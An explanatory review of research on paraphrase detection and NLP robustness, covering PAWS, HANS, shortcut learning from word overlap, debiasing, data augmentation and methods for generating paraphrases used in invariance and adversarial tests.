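- A new copy of BERT trains on a softened version of the teacher's probabilities, in which label j gets pⱼ^(1−β) / Σₖ pₖ^(1−β).

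Suppose the teacher gives "paraphrase" a probability of 0.95. If overlap doesn't help predict the label and β is 0, the new model trains on the same 0.95. If overlap predicts the label well and β is 0.8, the target drops to about 0.64, and at β = 1 it would be 0.5. The new model still learns from every pair, but it is trained to be less confident about the ones that are easy to label from overlap.

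Utama and colleagues compared this with two harsher methods. A product of experts trains the main model together with the overlap model and multiplies their probabilities, so the main model learns little from pairs that the overlap model already gets right. A learned mixin works similarly but lets the main model adjust the overlap model's influence. The table gives the accuracy on each label.

| Method | Quora paraphrases | Quora non-paraphrases | PAWS paraphrases | PAWS non-paraphrases |
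|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Learned mixin | 77.5% | 91.9% | 69.7% | 51.7% |

Ordinary BERT classified 97% of the PAWS paraphrases and 90% of the non-paraphrases as paraphrases, a gap of 7 points. Confidence regularisation widened the gap to 11 points, and the product of experts widened it to 21. So both methods made the model better at telling paraphrases from non-paraphrases, not just more likely to reject pairs. But the product of experts still accepted half of the non-paraphrases, and it missed many more true paraphrases than ordinary BERT did on both datasets.

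The Quora corpus gives these debiasing methods few counterexamples to learn from. The overlap model labelled almost 80% of the training pairs correctly, and on 53% of them it gave the right label a probability above 0.8. Confidence regularisation thus pushed many of the training targets towards 50–50. It did better after Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data, scoring 77.1% on the other PAWS pairs. An ordinary BERT trained on the same mixture scored 71.6%, and always answering "no" would score about 69%. On this evidence, debiasing works poorly without counterexamples in the training data but helps when they are included.

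### The same habit in entailment

Models that judge entailment can also rely on word overlap. They are usually trained on MNLI, which has about 393,000 sentence pairs made by paid workers who read one sentence and wrote others that it did or did not entail. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 entailments in MNLI in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. They found only 261 pairs with the same overlap but no entailment, and 133 of these differ by a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can classify them correctly by checking for "not".

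McCoy and colleagues used templates to build HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs. In half the pairs, the first sentence entails the second. In the other half it does not, even though it contains all the second sentence's words. For instance, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". BERT scored 84% on MNLI but 0% on such swaps of subject and object. People recruited online averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and did about equally well on both kinds of pair, so their errors probably had different causes from BERT's.

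As with PAWS, training on similar examples fixed most of the failures. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates, and the models then did very well on HANS, except that decomposable attention again failed wherever word order mattered. To check whether BERT had just memorised the templates, they left some out of training and tested it on those. BERT did well on some of the missing types, such as sentences opening with "certainly" or "probably". But when they left out the passive sentences that entail the other sentence in the pair and kept those that don't, BERT scored 0% on the missing ones, apparently because it had learned to label every passive as non-entailment.

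Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tested a much smaller amount of extra training data. They used a program to swap the subject and object in sentences from MNLI. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", with the label "not entailed". Some of these labels were wrong, because if a buyer met a seller, the seller presumably also met the buyer. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI. The table shows BERT's accuracy on HANS pairs in which the sentences share words but the first does not entail the second.

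| HANS pairs | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrases | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clauses | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Passives | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| All pairs of this kind | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |

The 405 pairs amount to about 0.1% of the training data. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%, and shuffling words at random instead of swapping subject and object did not reliably improve results. However, accuracy dropped from 96% to 77% on pairs where the sentences share their words and the first does entail the second. Accuracy also hardly improved on most of the harder HANS cases, in which the second sentence is an unbroken piece of the first. Accuracy on HANS as a whole therefore rose only from 57% to 62%.

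### The limits of small edits

The inverted sentences are near-copies with a changed label, so they should force a model to attend to whatever changes the label. But the model may then attend to nothing else. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) argues that editing one meaningful feature can keep a model from learning others that the editors left unchanged. For example, if people only turn positive reviews into negative ones by changing the adjectives, a model may not learn to recognize sarcasm. The benefit also levels off as such datasets grow, apparently because the new examples repeat the same few types of edit.

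Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, studied the problem with strings of ten numbers. The correct label depended on a pattern, such as whether the first number equalled the last, but in the original 200,000 training strings the pattern always came with the number 2. A network could therefore label every training string correctly by looking for a 2. Jha and colleagues then added counterexamples. With up to about 2,000 of them (1% of the data), the networks mostly replaced one crude rule about the 2 with another, and accuracy on some kinds of string fell. The networks began to use the pattern only when there were more counterexamples, and the hardest patterns needed the most.

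A model can therefore score better on a harder test by learning a new shortcut. *Think Twice* (2023) similarly found that question-answering models trained directly on other datasets did better on those datasets but still relied on surface cues more than people do.

### A dormant ability or a new one?

Min and colleagues proposed two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. BERT may have learned about subjects and objects from general text, but training on MNLI did not teach it to use that knowledge. In that case, a few examples of one construction should be enough to correct the failure, and should improve performance on other constructions too. Alternatively, BERT may lack the knowledge, in which case it would need many examples of each construction.

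The results for relative clauses and prepositional phrases suggest that BERT already had dormant knowledge of these constructions, since none of the added pairs was designed to teach them. The contrast with Jha and colleagues' networks also supports this explanation. Those networks had no earlier training to draw on, and a proportion of added examples several times larger mostly taught them another shortcut. BERT improved little on passives, however, and Min and colleagues concede that it may not have had the relevant knowledge.

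Differences between training runs also suggest that BERT could learn the ability. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports 100 runs of fine-tuning BERT on MNLI, which differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but on the HANS pairs with shared words, some did fairly well and others failed almost completely. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the successful and unsuccessful versions differ mainly in their later layers. This would be consistent with both retaining similar information about the sentence but using it differently.

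Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found more direct evidence that part of the apparent learning was a correction of overconfidence. A BERT trained only on MNLI could already separate many HANS entailments from non-entailments if only its most confident "yes" answers were counted. Retraining on forgettable pairs moved the best cut-off for a "yes" to the usual 0.5.

PAWS gives less support to the idea of a dormant ability. Tu and colleagues trained several models directly on HANS or PAWS, using about 12,000 examples. All of them quickly reached 100% on HANS, but they improved slowly on PAWS and reached only around 90% with the full set. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS, and structurally more complex. HANS sentences also come from a few templates, which are easy to memorise.

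DIIN's improvement is even harder to explain as purely the awakening of a dormant ability. The model had pretrained representations of single words but no other general language training. Yet the same PAWS pairs raised its score from 32.8% to 83.8%, almost as high as BERT's. Thousands of well-chosen pairs can evidently teach sensitivity to word order to a model that starts with little of it, so BERT's gain on PAWS doesn't show that BERT already had this sensitivity.

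The two explanations can both be partly right. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises work by Lovering and colleagues, who found that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model can be predicted from how easily the model can extract it after general training and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contains. Subject and object in a short sentence are easy for BERT to extract, so 405 examples are enough. The swapped roles in a long Wikipedia sentence take thousands of examples, probably because they are harder to extract.

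## Does a high score on PAWS show that a model grasps meaning?

After fine-tuning, BERT labels more than 90% of the Wikipedia pairs in PAWS correctly, while a bag-of-words model does no better than always answering "no". Zhang and colleagues concluded that PAWS measures sensitivity to word order and sentence structure. Others describe the task more ambitiously. *BidirLM* (2026), which introduces new encoders, calls PAWS-X a test of whether two sentences "convey the exact same meaning".

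The argument behind that description is that the sentences in a PAWS pair share nearly all their words, so a model that labels the pairs correctly must have worked out who did what to whom. By this reasoning, it should also recognise paraphrases elsewhere. But a model might label the pairs correctly using a crude sense of word order or some other clue in them, and what it learned might not carry over to ordinary sentences.

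### Shuffling the words

If a task depends on word order, scrambling a sentence should change a model's answers. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested this on the ordinary corpora. They fine-tuned BERT and two related networks, kept only the pairs a network labelled correctly, and balanced the two labels. Then they shuffled the words in the first sentence of each pair, so that "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" became "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?"

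A network that rejected every scrambled question would keep 50% of its correct answers, all of them on non-duplicates. The networks kept 83% on Quora and 84% on the Microsoft corpus. If they still rejected all the non-duplicates, they must have accepted about two-thirds of the scrambled duplicates.

Accepting a scrambled question is not absurd, since people can often guess what it was meant to ask. But Pham and colleagues also found that attention to word order barely improves a model's score on the ordinary Quora test. They first trained RoBERTa to spot sentences in which two words had changed places, then fine-tuned it on Quora. The extra training reduced the share of correct answers it kept on scrambled pairs from 88% to 77%, but raised its score on normal pairs only from 91.1% to 91.2%.

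Attention to word order helps a model score well on PAWS, but the model can learn this during fine-tuning. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha, Jia and colleagues trained copies of RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia articles whose sentences they had scrambled to different degrees. They then fine-tuned each copy on normal pairs from the Wikipedia part of PAWS.

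| General training before fine-tuning | Accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|
| Normal sentences | 94.5% |
| Scrambled, with some four-word sequences kept whole | 94.3% |
| Scrambled, with some two-word sequences kept whole | 93.5% |
| Fully scrambled sentences | 89.7% |
| Words drawn at random according to their frequency | 58.6% |
| None | 56.6% |
| Normal sentences, but the network receives no word positions | 57.2% |

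The copy of RoBERTa pretrained only on fully scrambled sentences came within five points of the ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy on PAWS, so it must have learned about word order from the 49,401 PAWS training pairs used for fine-tuning. When Sinha and colleagues scrambled those pairs too, accuracy dropped noticeably.

A high PAWS score is therefore weak evidence that general training taught a model grammar. Before fine-tuning, Sinha and colleagues also tested whether each copy chose the correct singular or plural verb when another noun stood between the subject and the verb. The normal copy was right 91% of the time and the fully scrambled copy 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning may have taught the scrambled copy some grammar, but that copy had learned little of it before then.

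### A clue in how the pairs were made

Of the swapped Wikipedia pairs, 88% are non-paraphrases, while 95% of the back-translated pairs are paraphrases. A model that could detect signs that words had been swapped would therefore be right most of the time, even if it did not understand either sentence.

The recombined pairs make the origin harder to spot, but they do not break its link with the label. Each one combines a swap, which usually changes the meaning, with a back-translation, which usually keeps it, so the label is usually "no". If the two are independent, the expected shares are:

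- 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.05 = 84% non-paraphrases
- 0.12 × 0.95 = 11% paraphrases
- 0.88 × 0.05 = 4% with an unknown label, which the researchers left out

About 88% of the labelled pairs would then be non-paraphrases, the same share as among plain swaps. So a model could still do well by answering "no" whenever two words have been swapped, even though a changed word would no longer signal a paraphrase.

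Answering "yes" to every back-translated pair and "no" to every pair that involves a swap would be right about 93% of the time on the Wikipedia part of PAWS, if that part includes all 26,897 back-translated pairs. BERT's best score in 2019 was 91.9%. The estimate comes from the published counts. The Wikipedia part has 65,401 pairs, of which about 28,900 are paraphrases. Back-translation would account for 25,521 of these paraphrases, leaving only about 3,400 among the other 38,500 pairs.

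This does not prove that models use the rule, and telling a swap from a harmless reordering already requires some sense of structure. The Quora part of PAWS is also evidence against models relying only on a pair's origin. All its pairs come from swapping, so a model cannot infer the label from their origin, yet BERT scored 85.0% on them after training on similar pairs.

Zhang and colleagues' automatic labels depended only on how each sentence pair was generated, but most were correct, so the gains from them do not settle whether a high score shows a grasp of meaning. Sinha and colleagues cite Yu and Ettinger (2021) on a more specific clue that may inflate PAWS scores, the distance between swapped words.

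A more direct check would be to score models separately on the exceptions, such as swaps that keep the meaning, because overall accuracy hides these cases. Wahle similarly objects to yes-or-no paraphrase labels in general because they do not show which changes in wording preserved the meaning.

### From PAWS to other sentence pairs

On PAWS-X, large language models did only slightly better than a coin flip and far worse than small models fine-tuned on PAWS, but their answers on ordinary sentence pairs looked more sensible. Puzzled by this contrast, Michail and colleagues built the PARAPHRASUS benchmark, which combines ten datasets in three challenges.

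The "classify" challenge contains both paraphrases and non-paraphrases. It uses PAWS-X, the test set of the Microsoft corpus, and 338 pairs that Michail and colleagues labelled themselves, all rated 4 to 5 out of 5 for similarity.

The "minimise" challenge contains only non-paraphrases, so every "yes" is an error. For three of its five datasets, Michail and colleagues took only pairs without entailment from the entailment collections SNLI, ANLI and XNLI. The other two contain pairs with scores from 0 to 3 from the similarity benchmark and from SICK, a collection of sentence pairs rated for relatedness.

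The "maximise" challenge contains only paraphrases, so every "no" answer is an error. It has 167 pairs from a manual for annotators who represent sentence meanings as graphs, and 600 pairs in which the same sentence is written at two reading levels.

The overall error is the average of the three challenge errors, each of which is an average over its datasets:

overall error = (classify error + minimise error + maximise error) / 3

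Large datasets do not dominate this measure. The manual's 167 pairs make up one-sixth of the result, and the 14,000 PAWS-X pairs make up one-ninth.

Michail and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, on the English Wikipedia part of PAWS. They compared it with a compressed version of Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that they did not fine-tune. Besides "paraphrases" and "semantically equivalent", they tried a third wording of the question, "expressing the same content". The table shows the percentage of errors.

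| Dataset | XLM-RoBERTa trained on PAWS | Llama, "paraphrases" | Llama, "semantically equivalent" | Llama, "same content" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 15.2 | 44.7 | 40.7 | 38.1 |
| Very similar natural pairs | 54.1 | 56.2 | 37.6 | 41.7 |
| Microsoft | 33.4 | 23.6 | 45.9 | 37.5 |
| SNLI | 32.4 | 7.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| ANLI | 7.2 | 13.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| XNLI | 26.7 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Similarity benchmark, scores 0 to 3 | 46.6 | 12.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
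| SICK | 37.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Annotation manual | 31.4 | 9.0 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| Reading levels | 5.3 | 14.7 | 47.3 | 37.5 |
| Overall error | 27.5 | 20.9 | 27.9 | 25.7 |

XLM-RoBERTa did well on PAWS-X but misclassified as paraphrases 46.6% of the clearly different pairs from the similarity benchmark. It was wrong on 54.1% of the very similar natural pairs, while always answering "no" would have been wrong on 32%. On the Microsoft corpus, it did about as well as always answering "yes".

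One possible reason is that PAWS contains no pairs of sentences on different topics, so the model never had to learn to reject them. Michail and colleagues tested this by replacing one sentence with a random one in some of the non-paraphrase training pairs. The overall error fell only to 26.3% when they changed a quarter of these pairs, and rose to 36.8% when they changed three-quarters. In the latter case, the model also accepted 69% of the pairs in the minimise challenge, presumably because it had learned to treat any two related sentences as paraphrases.

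Llama's error on PAWS-X was 44.7%, about the same as if it had always answered "no". But it mostly answered "yes", and called 79% of the PAWS training pairs paraphrases. It still had the lowest overall error when the question used the word "paraphrases". So neither Llama's low PAWS score nor XLM-RoBERTa's high one showed how well the model judged other pairs.

However, Llama's advantage depended on the prompt. When the question used "semantically equivalent" instead of "paraphrases", its average error fell from 9.3% to 1.2% on the minimise challenge but rose from 11.8% to 41.0% on the maximise challenge, leaving its overall error slightly higher than XLM-RoBERTa's. Adding four labelled PAWS pairs to the "paraphrases" question had a similar effect. The error on PAWS-X fell to 39.0%, but the model missed 31.6% of the paraphrases in the maximise challenge.

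Some of Llama's mistakes were elementary. It classified "The boy looked up the answer" and "The boy looked the answer up" as non-paraphrases with all three questions.

### Disputed labels

Wrong labels in PAWS could make a model's score too low. To test whether Llama's labels were better, Michail and colleagues replaced the human labels on the PAWS training pairs with Llama's answers and trained XLM-RoBERTa again. Its overall error on PARAPHRASUS rose from 27.5% to 46.4% when the labels came from Llama's answers to the "paraphrases" question. Even when a pair counted as a paraphrase only if Llama said "yes" to all three questions, the error was 34.3%.

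They did find individual labels that seemed doubtful. In one pair, the first sentence puts 568 wz.1902 guns in the Polish inventory in 1923, and the second puts 568 Polish guns "in the inventory of wz. 1902". PAWS labels them non-paraphrases, but Llama's answers to all three questions contradicted that label. The human label is defensible because the second sentence, read literally, makes a type of gun the owner of the inventory.

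*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) checked 160 PAWS pairs more systematically. The researchers combined the answers of four language models, including GPT-4, and found that the combined answer disagreed with the PAWS label on 22.5% of the pairs. Two of them then judged the disputed pairs without seeing the label or the models' answer. They sided with the models on about 10 pairs, which means 6.2% of the 160 labels were wrong. They upheld the label on the other 26 or so, so the models were wrong on about 16% of the sample.

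The researchers did not recheck pairs on which the models agreed with the label, so they could have missed errors there. They may also have counted some correct labels as errors, because they asked a different question from the PAWS raters. They asked whether the second text is factually consistent with the first, which is closer to one-way entailment than to paraphrase.

### Same meaning, few shared words

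PAWS contains only pairs with high word overlap, so a good score doesn't show whether a model can recognize paraphrases that share few words. Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, collected such pairs by paying people to rewrite sentences so that they kept the same meaning but looked as different as possible.

A program calculated the payment for each attempt, in dollars:

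payment = m / (1 + e^(5b))²

Here m is 1 if an entailment model predicts that each sentence entails the other, and 0 otherwise. The value b is the pair's similarity score from BLEURT, a neural network, and usually falls between −2.2 and 1.1. When m was 1, a BLEURT score of 0.5 earned less than a cent, 0 earned 25 cents, and −0.5 earned about 85 cents.

The task was hard for people too. Only 53% of their 5,007 attempts both preserved the meaning and had a BLEURT score of 0.5 or below. Nighojkar and Licato kept the failed attempts, which gave them both paraphrases and non-paraphrases.

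They then tested RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned on the Twitter URL corpus, and scored it with the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. RoBERTa scored 0.36 on the Microsoft test and 0.22 on the new test pairs. Adding 3,746 of the human-written pairs to its training data raised its score on the new test pairs to 0.44. Also adding about 138,000 machine-written pairs raised it to 0.53.

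These gains are hard to interpret because the entailment model supplied the labels for both training and testing. It labelled "Break a leg!" and "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent, and it rejected a pair in which one sentence only added that Fort Lauderdale is in Florida. RoBERTa may partly have learned to reproduce such labels. Nighojkar and Licato did not test a model trained on PAWS, so their experiment shows a general weakness in paraphrase detectors, not one specific to PAWS training.

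### Newer models and text embeddings

Later work shows that the 2024 Llama result does not hold for language models in general. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) tested language models and text-embedding models on PAWS-X. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and search engines compare these lists to find texts with similar meanings.

Deng selected English pairs so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases had nearly the same average word overlap. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

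Most of the 19 embedding models scored between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best reached 0.70. Peng and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2022, getting at most 62.6% accuracy on the Wikipedia part of PAWS when they directly compared sentence embeddings from three models. The scores in *Sentence Smith* (2025) are mostly above 0.90, but they come from a different test that pairs PAWS sentences with edited foils.

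Deng's language models did much better when they processed both sentences together than when they processed each one separately. To test them on the sentences together, Deng recorded the numbers inside each model at the end of the second sentence and trained a simple classifier to predict the label from them. To test them on the sentences separately, Deng trained the same kind of classifier on the numbers from both readings. Deng also asked the models directly whether the sentences meant the same thing, without training them on PAWS.

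| Model | Classifier, sentences read separately | Classifier, sentences read together | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

When Deng replaced the second sentence with an unrelated one, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, so it had been using the relation between the two sentences. The classifier could recover the label from Llama's internal state, so that state contained information about the difference even though Llama answered poorly. The Qwen models' answers also reflected the difference, and even the largest of these models is small compared with today's leading models.

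The 0.99 score still needs some caution, because if 6% of the labels in each class were wrong, a judge who always knew the true answer would score only about 0.94. These pairs could have had fewer wrong labels, or Qwen's higher score could be luck, since Deng used only 150 to 300 pairs. PAWS has also been public since 2019, so Qwen's training data could have included the test questions, a problem known as contamination.

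Whether a model reads two sentences separately or together matters for search. Deng simulated a help page whose entries were PAWS sentences, some with a word-swapped twin elsewhere on the page. For queries that matched an entry with a twin, comparing embeddings found the right entry 47% of the time. Having Qwen2.5 7B check the ten closest entries raised this to 90%.

As with XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuning on PAWS made the embedding models better at PAWS but worse at judging other sentences. Three of them reached 0.87–0.93 on PAWS-X, but their scores on Quora pairs with matched word overlap fell from 0.81–0.83 to 0.69–0.74. Their correlation with human similarity ratings also fell, from about 0.9 to about 0.6.

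The classifiers trained on the language models' internal states transferred better, though unevenly. Those trained only on Quora pairs scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on PAWS-X, so at least some of what they detected was not specific to PAWS. Those trained on PAWS scored between 0.72 and 0.75 on Quora, but only 0.48 to 0.61 on the Microsoft corpus, which uses a looser definition of paraphrase.

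## How are paraphrases generated, and how is their meaning checked?

PAWS tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. To run an invariance test on another task, such as answering questions or sorting reviews, researchers need rewordings that leave the right answer unchanged. A benchmark can contain thousands of questions, so they usually generate the rewordings with a program. If the program changes the right answer by mistake, a model that correctly changes its answer will appear to fail the test.

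### Back-translation on a large scale

Back-translation for PAWS took two translation programs, but Wieting and Gimpel (2017), in *ParaNMT-50M*, needed only one. They took more than 51 million Czech sentences that already had English translations, many of them film subtitles, and used it to translate the Czech into English again. Each sentence's old and new translations form a pair, such as "it was good in spite of the taste" and "despite the flavor, it felt good".

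Wieting and Gimpel's method produced more than 50 million pairs of uneven quality. Two experts rated 100 pairs from each of five bands of an automatic similarity score. In the top band, 86 pairs had the same meaning apart from unimportant details. The lower bands had 56, 33, 15 and 2 such pairs. Weighted by the size of each band, these ratings imply about 26 million strong paraphrases, a little below their estimate of 30 million. Many of the worst pairs came from mismatched Czech and English sentences in the original collection.

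Researchers can keep only the pairs with high scores, but the sentences in these pairs also share more of their wording. The average overlap in three-word sequences is 0.35 in the top score band, 0.17 in the next and close to zero in the lowest. A strict filter therefore removes heavily reworded pairs along with the errors, which makes the test easier.

### Controlling the grammar

Back-translation mostly replaces words and often keeps the sentence's structure. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, wanted to choose the structure themselves. They ran a parser, a program that draws the grammatical tree of a sentence, on the ParaNMT pairs. They then gave a network one sentence of each pair and the tree of the other, and trained it to write that other sentence.

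Few users would want to draw a whole tree, so they supply only its top two levels, called a template. For "She drove home", the template is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A second network expands the template into a full tree, and the paraphrase network writes a sentence that fits this tree.

A template that begins with a subordinate clause turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief". The new sentence is fluent but loses the doubt in "seem". A template poorly suited to the original sentence produced "look at the time the thief comes".

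Iyyer and colleagues tested two BiLSTM classifiers on these paraphrases. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other judged entailment in the SICK collection. They generated paraphrases with ten randomly chosen templates and called an example broken if the classifier got the original right but at least one paraphrase wrong. For comparison, they used the ten most probable back-translations. They then retrained the classifiers with paraphrases of the training sentences added and repeated the test. Among the paraphrases that broke an example, the last column of the table gives the share to which human raters assigned the original label.

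| Task | Paraphrases from | Broken before retraining | Broken after retraining | Label still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Controlled network | 41.8% | 31.4% | 77.1% |
| Film reviews | Back-translation | 20.2% | 20.0% | 68.1% |
| Entailment | Controlled network | 33.8% | 19.8% | 77.7% |
| Entailment | Back-translation | 20.4% | 11.2% | 81.0% |

Retraining on the controlled paraphrases prevented about a quarter of the breaks on film reviews and about two-fifths of those on entailment. Accuracy on the ordinary tests hardly changed. The training and test paraphrases used the same templates, so the gain may not extend to other sentence structures.

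Some of the breaks were genuine failures. The review classifier changed its answer when "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". But another paraphrase turned characters who were "often very creatively constructed" into characters "often built from memory", which removed the praise and gave some reason for a different answer. If 23% of the breaks on film reviews came from paraphrases that changed the meaning in this way, the true rate would be nearer 32% than 42%.

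### Searching for a rewording that fails

Iyyer and colleagues picked their templates without looking at the classifier's answers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, used the model's answers to guide their search for paraphrases. Their program generated many candidates by translating a sentence into Portuguese and French and back, then tried them on the model until its answer changed.

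A candidate x′ also had to be close enough in meaning to the original x, according to this score:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

P(x′|x) is the probability that the round trip through the other languages turns x into x′, and P(x|x) is the probability that it returns x unchanged. The score divides the first by the second because the probabilities of all possible results add up to 1, so when a sentence has many paraphrases, each has only a small probability, even if all are perfect. Ribeiro and colleagues set the minimum score at 0.0008 after asking people to judge a set of candidates. A rewording could therefore be 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence and still pass.

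The program next turned single successes into general rules. If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" changed the answer, the rule could be to replace "What" with "Which" everywhere, only before "color", or before any noun. Replacing it everywhere would also produce "Which is he doing?", so the program rejected that version. It kept a rule only if at least 90% of the sentences the rule produced passed the meaning score. From these, it chose a small set of rules that together changed as many correct answers as possible.

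Each example rule flipped between 1% and 4% of a model's correct answers. A reading-comprehension model gave the length of the Rhine as 1,230 km, but when the question ended in two question marks it answered "more than 1,050,000". A model that answered questions about pictures answered "pink" when asked for the "color" of a tray and "green" when asked for its "colour". Four rules together flipped more than 10% of that model's correct answers.

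Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 people with training in machine learning to write rules of their own. These flipped 3.0% of the correct answers about pictures and 3.3% of those about film reviews. After the same people removed any of the program's rules that changed the meaning, the remaining rules flipped 14.2% and 10.9%.

To repair the models, the researchers took the rules that at least 20 of the 26 people had accepted, applied them to the training data, and trained the models again. On examples that the models had answered correctly before those rules reworded them, the error rate fell from 12.6% for both models to 1.4% for the picture model and 3.4% for the review model. Accuracy on the ordinary data did not change significantly. This repair was larger than the one Iyyer and colleagues achieved, but narrower, because the models only had to learn to ignore a few fixed substitutions.

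### Prompting a language model

Researchers can ask a large language model for paraphrases. For *ParaFusion*, Jayawardena and Yapa (2024) gave ChatGPT about 700,000 sentences and asked for five rewordings of each that differed in both vocabulary and grammar. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. They told it to preserve the meaning, avoid negations and keep questions as questions. Given "Which planet is closest to the Sun?", a model might return "What is the name of the planet nearest the Sun?"

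Such a prompt gives little control over how the sentence changes. Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to make one specified type of change at a time. It succeeded in 82% of attempts to change the word order and 78% of attempts to substitute a synonym in context. It succeeded in only 46% of attempts to turn a word into a related form, as when the "smiling" in "a smiling senior policeman" becomes the verb "smiled", and in 38% of attempts to change a subordinate clause.

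Meier and colleagues suspect that a model that isn't told which types of paraphrase to use will keep using the types that are easy to produce. A test built from its paraphrases could then contain many new synonyms but few new sentence structures. This matters because Iyyer and colleagues' restructured sentences broke far more examples than the back-translations, which mostly changed words.

### What a failure rate means

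The 1–4% for a single rule and the 42% for ten templates measure different things. Testing a fixed or randomly chosen rewording shows how often a model fails when a sentence changes in that way, while a search shows how often at least one of the rewordings tried makes the model fail.

The second figure grows with the number of attempts. Suppose that each rewording of a question has a 2% chance of breaking the model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n rewordings breaks it is

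1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a model has a 2% chance of failing on each rewording of a question, and the failures are independent, the chance that it fails on at least one is 18% with ten rewordings and 64% with fifty, even though the model hasn't changed. In practice the failures are not independent, because some questions are more sensitive to wording than others, so the chance usually grows more slowly. Still, the result of a search for failures means little unless we know how many rewordings were tried.

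Ribeiro and colleagues used 100 pictures, each with a question that a model had answered correctly. For each question, their program searched for its best rewording that changed the model's answer. In 36% of comparisons, it found one that raters accepted as having the same meaning. When people chose from the program's five best candidates, the share rose to 45%. This doesn't mean that the model would give a wrong answer to 45% of users who worded those questions differently, because the program searched specifically for rewordings that changed the answer.

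Search is useful for finding faults, because an attacker who can try many wordings needs only one that works, and a developer can repair a fault once it is known. Measuring how reliably a model will serve ordinary users instead requires averaging its performance over a sample of ordinary rewordings.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, use sampling for this reason. GPT-4.1-mini wrote their rewordings without information about which ones would cause errors. They argue that real users vary their wording more, so the measured failure rates are a lower bound on what users would encounter. That is plausible for typos, dialect and missing context, but a language model may also choose elaborate wordings that few people would use.

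### How often the meaning drifts

Changes in meaning affect results whether the paraphrases come from search or sampling, because responses to every paraphrase are graded against the original answer. If a paraphrase changes the question, a model that answers the new question correctly gets no credit.

Paraphrases have often changed the original meaning even after filtering. Three raters judged 100 sentences from Iyyer and colleagues' network and found that 18% were not paraphrases, about the same as for back-translation. All 20 of Ribeiro and colleagues' rules for questions about pictures had passed the automatic meaning check, but their experts accepted only 8.7 of them on average. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", which turned "What is on?" into "What is in?" and changed the model's answer from "Lights" to "The television". For film reviews, the experts accepted 17.3 of 20 rules.

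Later generators still make such errors, though fewer. In Meier and colleagues' study, about 40% of ChatGPT's attempts failed to apply the requested change, and 17% of those failures altered the meaning. That is about 7% of all attempts, not counting any successful ones that also altered the meaning. Most failures preserved the meaning, since ChatGPT usually made a different change or returned the sentence unaltered. The requests were unusual, so the rate may be lower for ordinary prompts.

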